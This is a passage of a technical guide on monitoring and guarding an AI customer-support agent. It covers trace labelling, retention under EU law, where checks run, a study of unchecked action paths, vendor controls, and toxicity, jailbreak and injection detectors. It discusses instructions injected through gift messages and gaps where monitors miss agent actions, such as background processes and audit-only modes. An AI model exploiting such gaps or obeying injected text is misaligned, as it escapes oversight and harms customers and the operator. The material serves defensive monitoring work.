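Trust levels are harder to record, because one tool result can mix several. "Look up order" returns a delivery date from the retailer's own warehouse and a gift message that any shopper could have written. A single label on span 4 would be wrong for one of them, so the harness has to label each field separately. The labels also have to carry over to the next step, such as the handover between agents in Microsoft's email example. A cautious rule would give everything the model writes the lowest trust level of anything in its context. But one gift message would then make the rest of the conversation untrusted, including a legitimate refund, and reviewers may start to ignore the label. A compromise is to list each output's sources and check them only when a sensitive tool call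 follows.

A permission record needs more than an account name. If the agent uses one service account that can refund any order, every refund appears under the same name, whether the customer owned the order or guessed its number. The span for "issue refund" should include which customer the harness verified and how, the account that executed the call, the limit on that account and the identifier of any approval.

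Whether an agent's action counts as a violation depends on the policy version in force that day. If the retailer allows returns for 45 days only over Christmas, a refund on day 40 is correct in December but wrong in February. The conventions have fields for the model and the agent's version, but none of the spans described here has a field for the company's policy version. The retailer can add its own attributes for the policy and the system prompt, and should also add each detector's version. Wang recommends keeping such additions alongside the standard names so that general-purpose tools can still read the rest.

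A good test of the whole record is to plant a harmless instruction in the gift message on a test order, let the agent run, and give the trace to a colleague who doesn't know the instruction is there. If the colleague can't work out which text changed the agent's behaviour and who could have written it, the record is incomplete. Microsoft suggests that a system whose runs cannot be reconstructed may not be ready for production.

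### Looking for missing guardrails

A well-labelled trace can also expose steps that no check covered. Traccia, which Naik and colleagues described in July 2026, is built to do this. Most of the authors work for Algen.AI, the company behind it. The software reads finished spans and sorts the safety signals in them into three tiers, by how directly each signal shows that a guardrail acted:

| Tier | Signal | Example at the retailer |
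|---|---|---|
| A | A developer marked the span as a guardrail | The harness runs a check for injected instructions and labels it |
| B | The model provider reported a safety event | The provider stops a reply and gives "content filter" as the reason |
| C | Keywords in a tool's error message suggest one | "Issue refund" fails with an error that mentions a blocked request |

Tier C is the weakest because an error about a "blocked" bank card would contain the same word as an error from a safety filter. The tiers rank evidence by how direct it is, and they are not measured probabilities.

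The software also assigns each signal a result of "log only", "warn" or "block". Because it examines spans only after they finish, a "block" result cannot itself stop anything. Guardrails inside the application do the blocking earlier. In an example from Naik and colleagues, a loan-approval assistant has one guardrail that rejects a suspected injection before the text reaches the model, and another that replaces personal details with placeholders and lets the request continue.

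When the top span closes, another component notes whether the agent called a model and whether it used tools in that trace, compares this with the guardrail signals it found, and writes any gaps into a summary attribute. The kettle trace above has four model calls, three tool calls and no guardrail span, so all of it would presumably appear as uncovered. The component looks only for the presence of a check, without testing whether it works well. A guardrail that passes every refund would therefore count as coverage, while a sound check that nobody labelled could appear as missing. The summary is still useful when someone adds a tool and forgets the check that should go with it.

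### Redaction, sampling and storage

Customers type things that no form would ask for, such as a hospital stay that explains a late return, and the retailer's logs then hold health information. Full capture also makes the logs grow quickly, because each model call receives the whole conversation again. If the first call in the kettle trace has 3,000 input tokens and each later call has 200 more than the one before, the four calls have 13,200 in total, and the logs store the system prompt and the customer's message four times.

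OpenTelemetry offers three patterns for handling the content of inputs and outputs. The default stores none. A company can also put content on the spans, which suits testing environments and systems with little traffic. For production systems with sensitive data or heavy traffic, OpenTelemetry recommends keeping content in a separate store and putting only a reference on the span, so that engineers can investigate slow responses without opening the conversations. The conventions do not yet specify the format of this reference. Companies can also opt in to an event that stores inputs and outputs apart from the trace, though OpenTelemetry warns that some programming languages do not support events yet.

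**Redaction** removes personal details before the data leaves the application. Naik and colleagues do it by matching patterns, which works for email addresses and card numbers because they have a regular format. It would miss a description such as "my neighbour Mrs Okafor, the one with the blue door". Redaction can also destroy evidence. Checking the retailer's rule that order emails go only to the address on the account requires comparing two addresses. If redaction replaces both with the same placeholder, every email seems to comply. Replacing each address with a consistent code, computed with a secret key, allows the comparison without showing reviewers the address.

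**Sampling** saves money by storing only some traces. It works well for measuring response times but often misses rare violations. If the agent pays 20 wrongful refunds in a month and the retailer keeps a random 5% of traces, it keeps one of them on average and has a 36% chance of keeping none. Sampling each trace separately also breaks up conversations. The chance of keeping all three traces of a three-turn conversation is 1 in 8,000, so the retailer should decide once per conversation whether to keep all its traces.

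The tracing system should also wait until a request ends before deciding whether to keep its trace. At the start, the model and the operation are known, but not whether money will move. Waiting lets the system keep every trace with a refund, an error or a flag, and a small random share of the others for comparison.

OpenTelemetry allows a company to attach its own code for uploading content. Under its conventions, instrumentation should run that code whether or not sampling keeps the span. The upload also doesn't depend on the settings that put content on spans. A retailer's privacy team could therefore believe that the company stores 5% of conversations, or none, while forgotten upload code saves all of them.

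### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act can oblige a company to keep logs, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits what it may keep.

The EU AI Act's logging duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems operate. It does not require a transcript of every conversation. Article 19 requires providers, which supply the systems, to keep the automatically generated logs they control, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers, the companies that use them. Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise.

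The loan assistant that Naik and colleagues describe is high-risk under the Act because Annex III lists the assessment of people's creditworthiness. An agent that handles kettle returns normally would not be, but a retailer's support agent could become high-risk, with little change to the software, if it were allowed to decide who may pay in instalments.

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the duties on high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for the uses listed in Annex III. A company with a high-risk system should check the current consolidated text for the date that applies to it.

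The GDPR has applied since 25 May 2018, and it covers the kettle conversation if the customer is in the EU, whatever the risk class. It neither requires companies to store chat transcripts nor sets a fixed retention period for them. A company that stores them needs a legal basis and a stated purpose. It may keep only the data that purpose requires, must secure it, and must delete it when the purpose ends. Customers can ask for a copy or for deletion, although the company may refuse to delete data that it needs for a legal claim or must keep by law. Replacing names with codes reduces the risk, but the GDPR still applies while someone can link a code to a person. If an outside vendor stores the traces for the retailer, the two also need a data-processing contract.

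### How much to keep

Security teams have a strong case for recording everything. Microsoft argues that prompts and responses often contain the earliest sign of a new kind of attack, before anyone has written a detector for it. They also show whether an attack changed the agent's behaviour. This weakens the case for storing only the conversations that a detector flags, because detectors miss new attacks.

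The privacy reasons for limiting what is recorded are just as practical. A complete archive of conversations is a target for thieves, and most of it describes customers who did nothing unusual. OpenTelemetry leaves content out by default partly because of regulation and partly because operational data and user data often need different access rules. Its default applies to every company that installs the library, so it has to be more careful than a setting chosen by one company that knows its own risks. Wang advises writing a policy before turning capture on, covering which environments may record full text, what to filter, where the data may go, how long it is kept and who can retrieve it.

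Time matters more than the choice between all and nothing. The silent failures in Wu's system went unnoticed for up to 60 days, and Air Canada was still discussing its chatbot's answer with the traveller after three months. A retailer that deletes text after 30 days would have lost the evidence in both situations. It could reasonably keep all text for a few months, protect it well, and then keep only what it has a specific reason to hold:

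| Record | Kept for | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Spans without content, with versions, permissions and source labels | 12 months | Engineers and investigators |
| Full text of every session, redacted | 120 days | Investigators, with a log of each access |
| Full text of sessions with a confirmed violation or an open dispute | Until the case closes and the time for legal claims has passed | People working on the case |

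These periods are examples, and the retailer would have to justify its own by how long its disputes and investigations take. It also has to check how its vendor deletes data. Traccia deletes raw traces on a schedule that depends on the billing plan, but keeps review decisions in a separate database. A reviewer's note that a refund was wrongful could therefore remain after the trace that shows why is gone. The retailer has to delete detector verdicts too, because their explanations may quote the customer.

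## Deciding where the checks sit

For each of its six rules, the retailer has to decide when in the request the check runs and which software runs it. The timing determines what harm the check can still prevent. A stored trace can help the retailer explain a wrongful refund months later, but stopping one requires a check that runs before the refund is issued. The choice of software determines what evidence the check can read and whether some actions can take effect without being checked.

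### Five checkpoints in a request

A request has five checkpoints, moments when the harness can pause while a detector or a few lines of code examine what comes next.

| Checkpoint | What the retailer could catch there | What has already happened |
|---|---|---|
| User input | A jailbreak attempt, abusive language | Nothing |
| Retrieved text | Instructions planted in a document, an outdated returns policy | A search |
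| Proposed tool call | A refund after 30 days, an email to a stranger | Any earlier tool calls |
| Tool result | Instructions in a gift message, another customer's details | This tool call too |
| Final reply | The 90-day promise, an insult, legal advice | Every tool call |

Stopping a jailbreak attempt at the first checkpoint saves the retailer the cost of a call to the main model. But a check on user input would miss a malicious gift message in a polite customer's order. If the check reads only the latest user message, it can also miss an attempt spread over several turns.

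Some retrieved text can be checked before any customer writes in. If only the retailer's staff can edit the returns policy, the retailer can scan each new version for planted text once, when someone saves it, without delaying the customer. A public web page can change between requests, so the harness has to check it every time.

The retailer's three code rules belong at the proposed tool call, the last point before money moves. The call contains only an order number and an amount, so the check needs other facts. Under the Agent Control Specification, an open format that Microsoft published in June 2026, the harness passes the policy software a snapshot at each checkpoint. The snapshot can include the user's role, earlier tool calls and approvals. The policy software keeps no record of earlier checks, so if the harness leaves earlier refunds out of the snapshot, a second $150 refund on the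 same order will pass even though the retailer's limit is $200 in total.

A check on a tool's result mainly protects the next model call by keeping injected instructions out of the context. It comes too late to stop the tool itself. Microsoft says that when its agent-building platform, Foundry, detects malicious text at this point, it stops the agent before the agent can save the text.

The retailer can catch the 90-day error by checking the final reply. That check can also compare the reply with the trace, which would expose a message promising a refund that no tool call issued.

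Products check a request at different points. Foundry has four checkpoints and treats document search as a tool, so retrieved text counts as a tool result. The Agent Control Specification has eight, adding checkpoints at the start and end of the agent's run and before and after each model call. Neither has a separate checkpoint for retrieval, so the retailer should find out where the product it uses checks retrieved text.

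### Three positions for the software

A check can run in a network gateway, in the harness, or in the operating system kernel. Microsoft points out that a rule in the system prompt doesn't count as a check, because nothing enforces it.

A gateway is a separate program that relays traffic between the harness and its tools. If the refund service is behind one, the gateway can read the tool's name, the order number (4471) and the amount ($60), and block the request. A security team can set rules there for many agents at once, whatever software they were built with. But the gateway can act only on traffic that goes through it, and it has no access to the conversation unless the harness sends it.

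Some gateways sit in front of the agent instead of in front of its tools. NeuralTrust, a security vendor, documents one for agents hosted on Foundry. It can read the user's input, the final reply, and any tool calls and results listed in the response. Such a gateway could hold back a bad reply, but the tool calls run on the hosting side, so a bad refund would presumably have gone through before the call appeared in the response.

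The harness has the most context because it can read the tool call together with the whole session, which suits rules that depend on what happened earlier. Its weakness is that the developers who build the agent also control the check, and each agent framework has its own way of attaching one. A company with four frameworks may have to write the $200 rule four times and keep the copies consistent. Microsoft designed its specification to let several frameworks load the same rule file.

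Programs have to go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file, start another program or use the network. A monitor there can therefore record actions that the harness never logged. But it would show the kettle refund only as a connection from the harness to the payment server, without the order number, the amount or the customer. It would also record the activity of unrelated programs on the same machine, which someone has to filter out.

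### How much each position covers

In *guardscope*, published in November 2026, Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U worked out how many kinds of action a check in each position covers, then measured part of that coverage. They began with an inventory of 15 action paths, the routes by which an agent's decision can have an effect. A call to a tool server over the network is one path, and calls to a tool server on the same machine account for two more. Others include tools that run inside the harness, programs the harness starts, direct network connections, work passed to another agent, and scheduled jobs. They derived the inventory, which may be incomplete, from the behaviour of existing harnesses, with two AI models proposing and reviewing candidates.

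They then described eight designs, from no control to a control in the kernel, and worked out which paths each design checks. A path counts as checked if it crosses a point where a policy can evaluate the action.

| Design | Paths checked, of 15 | Depends on set-up | What the check can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 0 | 0 | Nothing |
| Gateway for tool servers on the network | 1 | 3 | Content and headers of tool calls |
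| The same, with other outbound traffic blocked | 1, and 1 blocked | 4 | The same |
| The same, with local tool servers also routed through the gateway | 3, and 1 blocked | 4 | The same |
| Harness permissions | 5 | 1 | Tool name, arguments, session |
| Harness permissions and a gateway | 5 | 1 | Both of the above |
| Policy engine inside the agent's process | 5 | 1 | Argument values |
| Kernel | 13 | 1 | Files, network addresses, process history |

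The design with the widest coverage has the least information about what each action means. A kernel control could stop the agent from contacting an unknown server, but it couldn't apply the 30-day rule.

Adding a gateway to harness permissions doesn't raise the number of paths that are always checked, because the one path the gateway always checks is already among the harness's five. The analysis seems slightly inconsistent here, since it lists two further paths as depending on set-up with a gateway alone, but as unchecked when the same gateway is combined with harness permissions. Five paths go unchecked in every design that doesn't put checks in the kernel. One of them is a background program that keeps running after the tool call that started it ends.

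To test the analysis, Toyoda and colleagues ran a set of 15 actions under every design. The actions cover only four of the 15 paths: network tool calls, one kind of local tool call, operations that a tool performs directly on the machine, and direct network connections. The test software replayed the actions from a script, without a language model, so every run executed the same ones.

A control's own log cannot show what the control missed, so the researchers used a separate sensor to record kernel activity and compared that record with the log. Each run started only after the control had refused a forbidden action and logged the refusal. When a control later logged a refusal, they checked the kernel record to confirm that the action had not taken effect.

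The results matched the analysis for the paths tested. Under harness permissions with a gateway, all seven tool calls went through a check. The other eight actions, such as writing a file or starting a program, took effect without one. A second harness, tested only with the plain gateway, gave the same counts as the first did in that design.

ActPlane, the only kernel-level control in the researchers' classification, checked seven of the 15 actions, allowing six and stopping one. The eight it didn't check were all seven tool calls and one network action that falls into a documented gap in ActPlane. This is well short of the 13 actions that a kernel control could check at most, because such a control covers only the kinds of event its developers have connected it to. ActPlane also failed to load on two other Linux kernel versions that the researchers tried.

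By these counts, the harness checks and ActPlane together would have covered 14 of the 15 actions, because each checked nearly everything the other missed. Toyoda and colleagues recommend combining layers this way but did not run the combination.

Their evidence for the other 11 paths, and for everything in the "depends on set-up" column, comes only from analysis. "Checked" also doesn't mean the decision was right. The tests included no attacks, and the accuracy of the detectors behind a check is a separate question.

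The counts also give every path equal weight, which makes sense for a coding agent that can run any program, but less sense for the kettle agent. If the harness offers three tools and no way to run programs or open files, most of the 15 paths don't exist, and all the money moves along one of those that remain. The retailer would gain more from checking refunds in the harness, and again in the refund service, than from installing a kernel monitor. The refund service is a good second place to check because every refund has to go through it, no matter which program sends the request.

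### What commercial platforms check

Many companies will get some of these checks from the platform that hosts their agents. Toyoda and colleagues class two Microsoft products, Foundry and Agent 365, as plain gateways, based on documentation rather than testing. According to that documentation, coverage depends on how a company built and registered its agent.

Foundry's guardrails can check user input, proposed tool calls, tool results and the final reply. Classifiers look for hate, violence, jailbreak attempts, injected instructions and several other risks. As of June 2026, Microsoft listed guardrails for agents as a preview feature, available only for agents built in Foundry's agent service. An agent's guardrail completely replaces its model's guardrail. If the retailer gives its agent a guardrail that checks only the input and the reply for violent content, nothing scans tool calls for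 violent content, even if the model's guardrail is set to do so.

Two other gaps affect the retailer directly. Controls on tool calls work only for tools that support moderation, and Microsoft listed eight kinds that did as of April 2026. Foundry's groundedness check, which tests whether source documents support a reply, is the built-in check closest to what the 90-day reply requires, but it worked only for models, not for agents.

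Microsoft's *Your Agents Are Running. But Are They Safe and Compliant?*, a post of 18 November 2026, describes a broader set of controls, in which a managed policy engine would let companies combine exact business rules, classifiers and judge models (general language models prompted to apply a rule). In one example, an AI insurance agent would need proof of the customer's identity before changing a policy's beneficiary, and a judge model would look for signs of coercion. Microsoft calls its examples illustrative and notes that availability depends on the control and the checkpoint.

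The post also introduces a dashboard that shows which agents break company-wide requirements, such as using only approved models or having certain guardrails. It has two enforcement settings. "Audit" reports agents that break a requirement but blocks nothing. "Deny", where Microsoft supports it, stops anyone from creating or changing an agent in a way that breaks the requirement, but existing agents that break it are only flagged and keep running. Neither setting would stop a wrongful refund. The post warns that a correctly configured agent can still attempt an action that breaks a business rule.

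Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents with little code, can use the company's security product, Defender, to check an agent's actions. Microsoft says that before the agent runs a tool or searches a knowledge source, Copilot Studio sends Defender the planned action, its parameters, the outputs of earlier steps and details about the user. If Defender flags the action as suspicious, it blocks the call, notifies the user and raises an alert, according to Microsoft's set-up guide.

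Agent 365, launched in May 2026, is a registry and control system for agents from many sources, but registering an agent there does not guarantee that anything can stop its actions. According to devicebase's *(Preview) Microsoft Defender now integrates with Microsoft Agent 365* (2026), a copy of Microsoft's April release note, agents that include Agent 365's software kit get threat detection, alerts and searchable records. Those that call their tools through Agent 365's tooling gateway also get a check that can block a call before it runs. Trent, in *Runtime Protection for Agents*, writes that the gateway also evaluates tool responses.

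Even then, the gateway may record actions without blocking them. In *Security Monitoring of AI Agents in Microsoft Defender XDR*, a practical guide from the firm Compass Security, Scalzi (2026) notes that the default rule runs in audit mode and recommends adding one that blocks. Trent explains that in audit mode Defender records the action but lets it go ahead. An administrator who saw the retailer's wrongful refunds in Defender's records could easily assume that Defender had stopped them.

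| Microsoft product | Checkpoints | Can it block? | What it records | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundry guardrails | Input, tool call, tool result, reply | Yes | Inputs, replies, model and tool calls, errors, if tracing is on | Microsoft, June 2026 |
| Copilot Studio with Defender | Tool call, including searches | Yes | An alert for each blocked call | Microsoft, January 2026 |
| Agent 365, tooling gateway | Tool call, tool result | Only with a blocking rule | Matching activity and alerts | devicebase, April 2026; Scalzi, November 2026 |
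| Agent 365, software kit only | None before the action | No | Activity and alerts | devicebase, April 2026 |
| Defender on employees' devices | Input, tool call, tool result | Yes, in block mode | Detections | Scalzi, November 2026 |

The entry on Foundry's traces comes from Microsoft's *The Governance Layer Every Enterprise AI Agent Needs* (2026), also dated 18 November. The last row covers agents that run on an employee's own computer, where Microsoft describes checks on prompts, tool calls and tool responses. Scalzi lists four supported products, all coding agents such as Claude Code, and notes that the feature still required a beta version of Defender.

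Amazon, Google and Salesforce sell their own controls. As of late 2025, Amazon Bedrock Guardrails checked user input and model output, and a company could submit other text to it, such as a retrieved page. Amazon's AgentCore had a preview feature that checked tool calls against written rules at a gateway before they ran. Google's Model Armor screened prompts and responses for jailbreak attempts, sensitive data and harmful content. Salesforce passed Agentforce's text through a "trust layer" that scored toxicity and kept an audit trail. These products change quickly, so a buyer should confirm each checkpoint in the current documentation.

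Whether a response waits for its check matters on any platform. Google Cloud offers supervisor agents that monitor whether a conversational agent calls its tools properly. In blocking mode, the agent's response waits for the supervisor's assessment. In non-blocking mode, the agent continues without waiting, so a bad reply may reach the customer before the assessment is finished.

A company with agents on several platforms can at least combine their records. Agent 365 imports agents from Amazon, Google, Salesforce and others into its registry. Microsoft (2026) reports that Agent 365 also shows, on some platforms, what each agent was asked, which tools it called and whether it succeeded.

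This kind of documentation shows where a check can run but not how well it works. The November post describes tools meant to "prove" that controls hold, but gives no recall or false-positive rate for any of them. Microsoft estimates that each checkpoint adds about 50 to 100 milliseconds of delay, depending on the length of the text and the number of controls. The kettle request would need nine checks: one on the input, one on the retrieved passages, three on proposed tool calls, three on tool results and one on the reply. Run one after another, they would add 0.45 to 0.9 seconds to a request that took 4.6 seconds. The retailer should time the checks on its own traffic, because the delay figure is the vendor's own estimate.

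### Auditing coverage

The retailer can check its coverage using a test account and a spreadsheet with one row for each action the agent can take.

1. List everything the agent can cause to happen. Work from the code and the permissions on the agent's accounts, because the system prompt may describe three tools while the account allows much more. The 15 paths in *guardscope* are a useful checklist for abilities that nobody thinks of as tools, such as scheduled jobs. Foundry has a guided set-up from Microsoft that maps answers about an agent to risks and suggests where to put the controls.
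2. Remove every ability that the agent doesn't need. This closes a gap without adding a check that someone has to maintain.
3. For each remaining action, write down the rule that applies, the checkpoint, the position of the check and the evidence it can read. Compare that evidence with what the rule requires.
4. Look at the live settings. Find out whether each check blocks or only audits, whether it supports the tool in question, and which guardrail is in force. Labels can mislead. Foundry's "Low" threshold flags content of low severity and above, which makes it the strictest level, but Microsoft's page calls it the least restrictive.
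5. On the test account, attempt one action that each check must refuse and one that it must allow. For the $200 rule, these could be a $201 refund and a $199 refund on separate test orders, neither with a recorded approval. If the agent can reach the same tool by two routes, test both.
6. Confirm the outcome in a record that the check does not write, such as the payment ledger or the mail server's log. Mark each action as checked, blocked by something else, or unchecked. If the check logged a refusal but the ledger shows a payment, the check isn't working.
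7. Route each unchecked action through a check or remove it. If neither is possible, monitor the action after the fact and have a named person accept the risk.
8. Repeat the tests whenever someone adds a tool, changes a permission or updates the harness or the platform.

Suppose the retailer's gateway enforces the rule that order emails go only to the address on the customer's account. In step 5, a tester has the agent send an order email to a different address that the retailer also controls. The email arrives, but the gateway's log has no entry for it because the email tool runs on the same machine as the harness, so the request never crossed the network. The retailer could move the rule into the harness or route the email tool through the gateway, then repeat the test.

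## Detecting toxic text, jailbreaks and injected instructions

Code can enforce a $200 refund limit, but it can't recognise an insult. A check on the retailer's rule against hateful and abusive language has to interpret text. So does a check for either of two threats that the handbook doesn't mention: jailbreak attempts in what customers write, and injected instructions in what the agent reads. Three kinds of detector can do this work: guard models, judge models, and encoder classifiers, which are much smaller and produce only scores. (A fourth kind, the probe, reads the agent model's internal activations and has its own section.)

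### How a guard model scores a text

A language model predicts the next token, and a guard model turns that prediction into a verdict. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) described the first widely known guard model, which Meta released that December. Suppose the retailer uses it to check a reply saying that people from the customer's country usually return things dirty.

1. Software fills in a template with four parts: the task (judge the user's messages or judge the agent's), a numbered list of categories with a description of each, the conversation, and the output format.
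2. The guard model processes the template and gives every possible next token a probability. Because of its training, nearly all the probability goes to two tokens, "safe" and "unsafe".
3. The software takes the probability of "unsafe" as the score. A score of 0.83 would raise a flag at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.9.
4. If the first token is "unsafe", the model generates a second line listing the categories that the text violates.

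A company that needs only the score can stop after the first token, which saves time.

The task in step 1 matters because a harmless question can get a harmful answer. In an example from Inan and colleagues, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the agent suggests stealing one from a zoo. The guard should label the user's message safe and the agent's reply unsafe.

The category list matters just as much. The 2023 model had six categories, and the one for hate covered slurs and hostility towards people because of characteristics such as race or disability. A reply that calls the customer an idiot doesn't clearly belong in any of the six, so it could pass even if the guard worked perfectly. The retailer should compare a guard's categories with its own rule before looking at accuracy figures.

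Inan and colleagues trained the model on about 10,000 labelled prompts and responses. In some examples they deleted the violated category from the template and changed the label to "safe", so that the model would learn to judge only by the categories listed. The DynaBench results showed that later versions were still not good at enforcing a company's own policies.

Pham and colleagues found large gaps between guards' confidence and their accuracy on unfamiliar formats, so a score of 0.83 doesn't mean that 83 out of 100 such replies are unsafe. To narrow the gaps, they rewrote 1,000 safety cases in several forms, such as a single prompt, a long conversation and an agent's trace, and trained a small guard to treat all the forms alike. On three benchmarks with formats the guard had not trained on, the average gap shrank by 35 points.

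### A third label, and a version for streamed text

Guards with only "safe" and "unsafe" labels must assign one of them even when reasonable companies disagree about which is right. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard adds a third label, "controversial", for text whose harmfulness depends on context or on the policy being applied. Its categories are also broader, and one explicitly includes insults and harassment.

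Few training examples came with the third label, "controversial", so the developers had to assign it themselves. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), they split the training data in half and trained two models on each half, a lenient one with extra safe examples and a strict one with extra unsafe examples. Each pair of models then labelled the half it had not trained on, and the developers marked the examples on which the two disagreed as controversial.

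A company can treat controversial text as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode). This choice can matter more than which model it uses. On Aegis, a test set with a severe labelling policy, the largest Qwen3Guard had an F1 score, which combines recall and precision, of 91.4% in strict mode and 76.0% in loose mode. On the more permissive ToxicChat, it scored 68.9% in strict mode and 82.8% in loose mode. The retailer might use strict mode for the agent's replies, because the agent has no reason to write borderline text, and loose mode for customers' messages, because customers may have a good reason to be angry.

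Chat products often show a reply as the model generates it, so a guard that needs the finished text would check it too late. The software could send the guard all the text so far after every 32 tokens, but the guard would then process the earlier text again each time. Qwen3Guard's streaming version labels each new token without reprocessing the earlier ones. It does this with small classification layers added to the end of the model, one set for the user's message and one for the reply.

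To train the guard, the developers had to find the token at which each bad reply turned bad. They cut replies after each token and had several models write continuations. A token counted as the turning point if at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial, and if a judge model that saw only the text so far agreed that it was already unsafe. In use, the guard raises a flag only when two tokens in a row look bad, so a single odd word doesn't stop a reply.

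The streaming version scores about two points lower than the ordinary one on average. In about 86% of the 813 bad replies in one test, it raised its first flag in the sentence that human labellers had marked as the start of the problem. By then, the customer may already have read half of that sentence.

### Encoders and judges

An encoder classifier reads the whole text and outputs one number for each of its fixed labels, without generating any words. Meta's Prompt Guard 2, which screens for attacks, comes in versions with 22 million and 86 million parameters, compared with 8 billion for the largest Qwen3Guard. Models this small can process a text in about 0.03 seconds. However, an encoder normally can't take a written policy as input or explain its scores.

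A judge model needs no training. An employee writes a question, such as whether a reply insults the customer, and a general model answers it. However, the wording of the question affects the results in ways that are hard to predict. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared three wordings on 1,400 prompts. GPT-5.2 was right 93.9% of the time with a short request to classify the prompt as harmful or not, but only 86.1% of the time with a longer, policy-style request. Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved from 74.5% to 84.5% with the longer request. A wording that works for one judge may need to change when the retailer switches models.

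### Why toxicity depends on context

A detector that relies only on a message's wording can flag a victim of abuse as the abuser. For example, it might flag a customer who writes that the courier called her a stupid cow and asks for an apology. Giving the detector the whole conversation, with each message labeled by who wrote it, helps, although even GPT-5.5 sometimes confused quoting with endorsing in the SafePyramid tests.

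Other mistakes repeatedly affect the same groups of people. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review of this research, describes a 2019 study in which classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive. Another study from that year found a similar bias in classifiers trained on each of five Twitter datasets. A classifier can also learn to treat a word for an identity, such as "gay", as abuse if the word appears mostly in abusive training examples. The review also reports that a widely used scoring service rated many accounts of prominent American drag queens as more toxic than those of white nationalists.

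Part of the bias comes from the training labels, which depend partly on who was hired to produce them. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), 641 people of different races and political leanings rated 15 posts. Raters who were more conservative tended to find African American English more toxic. Scores from Perspective API, a popular toxicity detector, matched the ratings of people with some identities and attitudes better than those of others.

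In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) found that toxic-bert, a widely used encoder, gave texts in African American English toxicity scores 1.8 times as high on average as texts in standard American English, and "identity hate" scores 8.8 times as high. Ghimire argues that the larger harm comes from the seemingly neutral threshold people then set. If the retailer's threshold falls between the typical scores of two groups, even a modest difference in scores will lead the agent to refuse to help many polite customers from one group and almost none from the other.

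Better training can reduce racial bias in hate speech classifiers. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Xia, Field and Tsvetkov, 2020) trained a classifier to rely less on signs of dialect. This substantially reduced false positives on African American English, with little loss in detecting hate speech.

Newer and larger models still show this bias. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) reports that 18 of 19 language models rated speakers of African American English as more toxic. The average gap in toxicity ratings was about half the gap in intelligence ratings for the same speakers. The tests measured ratings, not blocking decisions, so they don't show how many customers a judge model would wrongly flag. But the retailer can't assume that replacing an old encoder with a modern judge makes the check fair. It should measure false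 positives separately for each dialect its customers use.

Reclaimed words, slurs that members of the targeted group use among themselves, are harder still because their meaning depends on the speaker. *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE* (2026) used a tweet and its author's profile to estimate whether the author was likely to be LGBTQ+. On Italian and Spanish tweets, adding this information did no better than a strong classifier without it. A retailer would have another reason not to try this, because guessing customers' sexual orientation would create sensitive data it doesn't need. Knowing the speaker's group would not be enough anyway. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), written by members of communities that have reclaimed such words, reports that attitudes differ within these communities and that automated moderation fails to reflect this. The retailer's agent doesn't need to use slurs, so the difficulty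 arises only with customers' messages, where the retailer can respond more gently than by blocking them.

Language coverage is where newer guards have improved most. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives these F1 scores for detecting toxic prompts:

| Guard model | English | Arabic | Average of 30 less-covered languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | 93.9% | 17.3% | 37.5% |
| NemoGuard-8B | 95.4% | 21.1% | 35.7% |
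| PolyGuard-Qwen-7B | 91.2% | 84.9% | 78.6% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, strict | 92.1% | 88.4% | 83.9% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, loose | 74.8% | 43.5% | 43.9% |

A retailer that tested only in English would have ranked NemoGuard first and then missed most abuse in Arabic. The last row shows that loose mode lets through a lot of toxic text that the model classifies as merely controversial.

These are the developer's own figures, but an outside comparison also favours Qwen3Guard over Meta's guard. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 guard models on English and Chinese prompts. The largest Qwen3Guard scored 87.3% in English and 92.3% in Chinese, against 69.1% and 57.4% for Llama Guard 4. One of the three models that voted on the correct labels was itself a Qwen model, which may have raised Qwen3Guard's scores. None of the 18 guards scored above 15% at identifying the words that made a text unsafe,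 so a reviewer should read the whole message rather than rely on the phrase a guard singles out.

### An independent comparison of 33 detectors

Most accuracy figures for guards come from the companies that make the guards. BELLS-O, first released in June 2026 and later revised, is an exception, since none of its authors works for a guardrail vendor. It reports recall, false-positive rate, delay and cost for 33 systems from 17 developers. The systems include specialised detectors (guard models and encoders) and general models prompted as judges.

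Waibl and colleagues built two test sets for ordinary harmful content. The input set has 1,100 harmful prompts in 11 categories, from hate speech to cyberattacks, and 300 harmless ones. The output set has 1,000 harmful prompt-and-response pairs and 300 harmless ones. They ran these tests five times. The table shows the leading systems, along with Llama Guard 4 for comparison. The differences in recall among the leading systems were not statistically significant.

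| Text checked | Detector | Kind | Recall | False positives | Seconds | Cost per 1,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, strict | Guard | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0.19 | $0.13 |
| Input | gpt-oss-120b | General | 93.5% | 0.3% | 0.72 | $0.06 |
| Input | Ministral 3B | General | 92.9% | 1.7% | 0.43 | $0.03 |
| Input | Llama Guard 4 | Guard | 70.4% | 2.0% | 0.29 | $0.05 |
| Output | Ministral 3B | General | 96.1% | 6.9% | 0.44 | $0.01 |
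| Output | Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, strict | Guard | 95.8% | 0.0% | 0.13 | $0.09 |
| Output | GPT-5.2 | General | 95.4% | 0.0% | 1.12 | $0.95 |
| Output | gpt-oss-120b | General | 94.6% | 0.2% | 0.76 | $0.11 |
| Output | PolyGuard-Qwen | Guard | 94.3% | 0.3% | 0.37 | $0.24 |

The best specialised detectors and the best general models catch about the same share of harmful text, but the typical specialised detector is about five times faster. Cost depends mostly on how a company runs the model. Checking 1,000 inputs with Qwen3Guard costs $0.13, but less than half a cent when it processes many texts at once.

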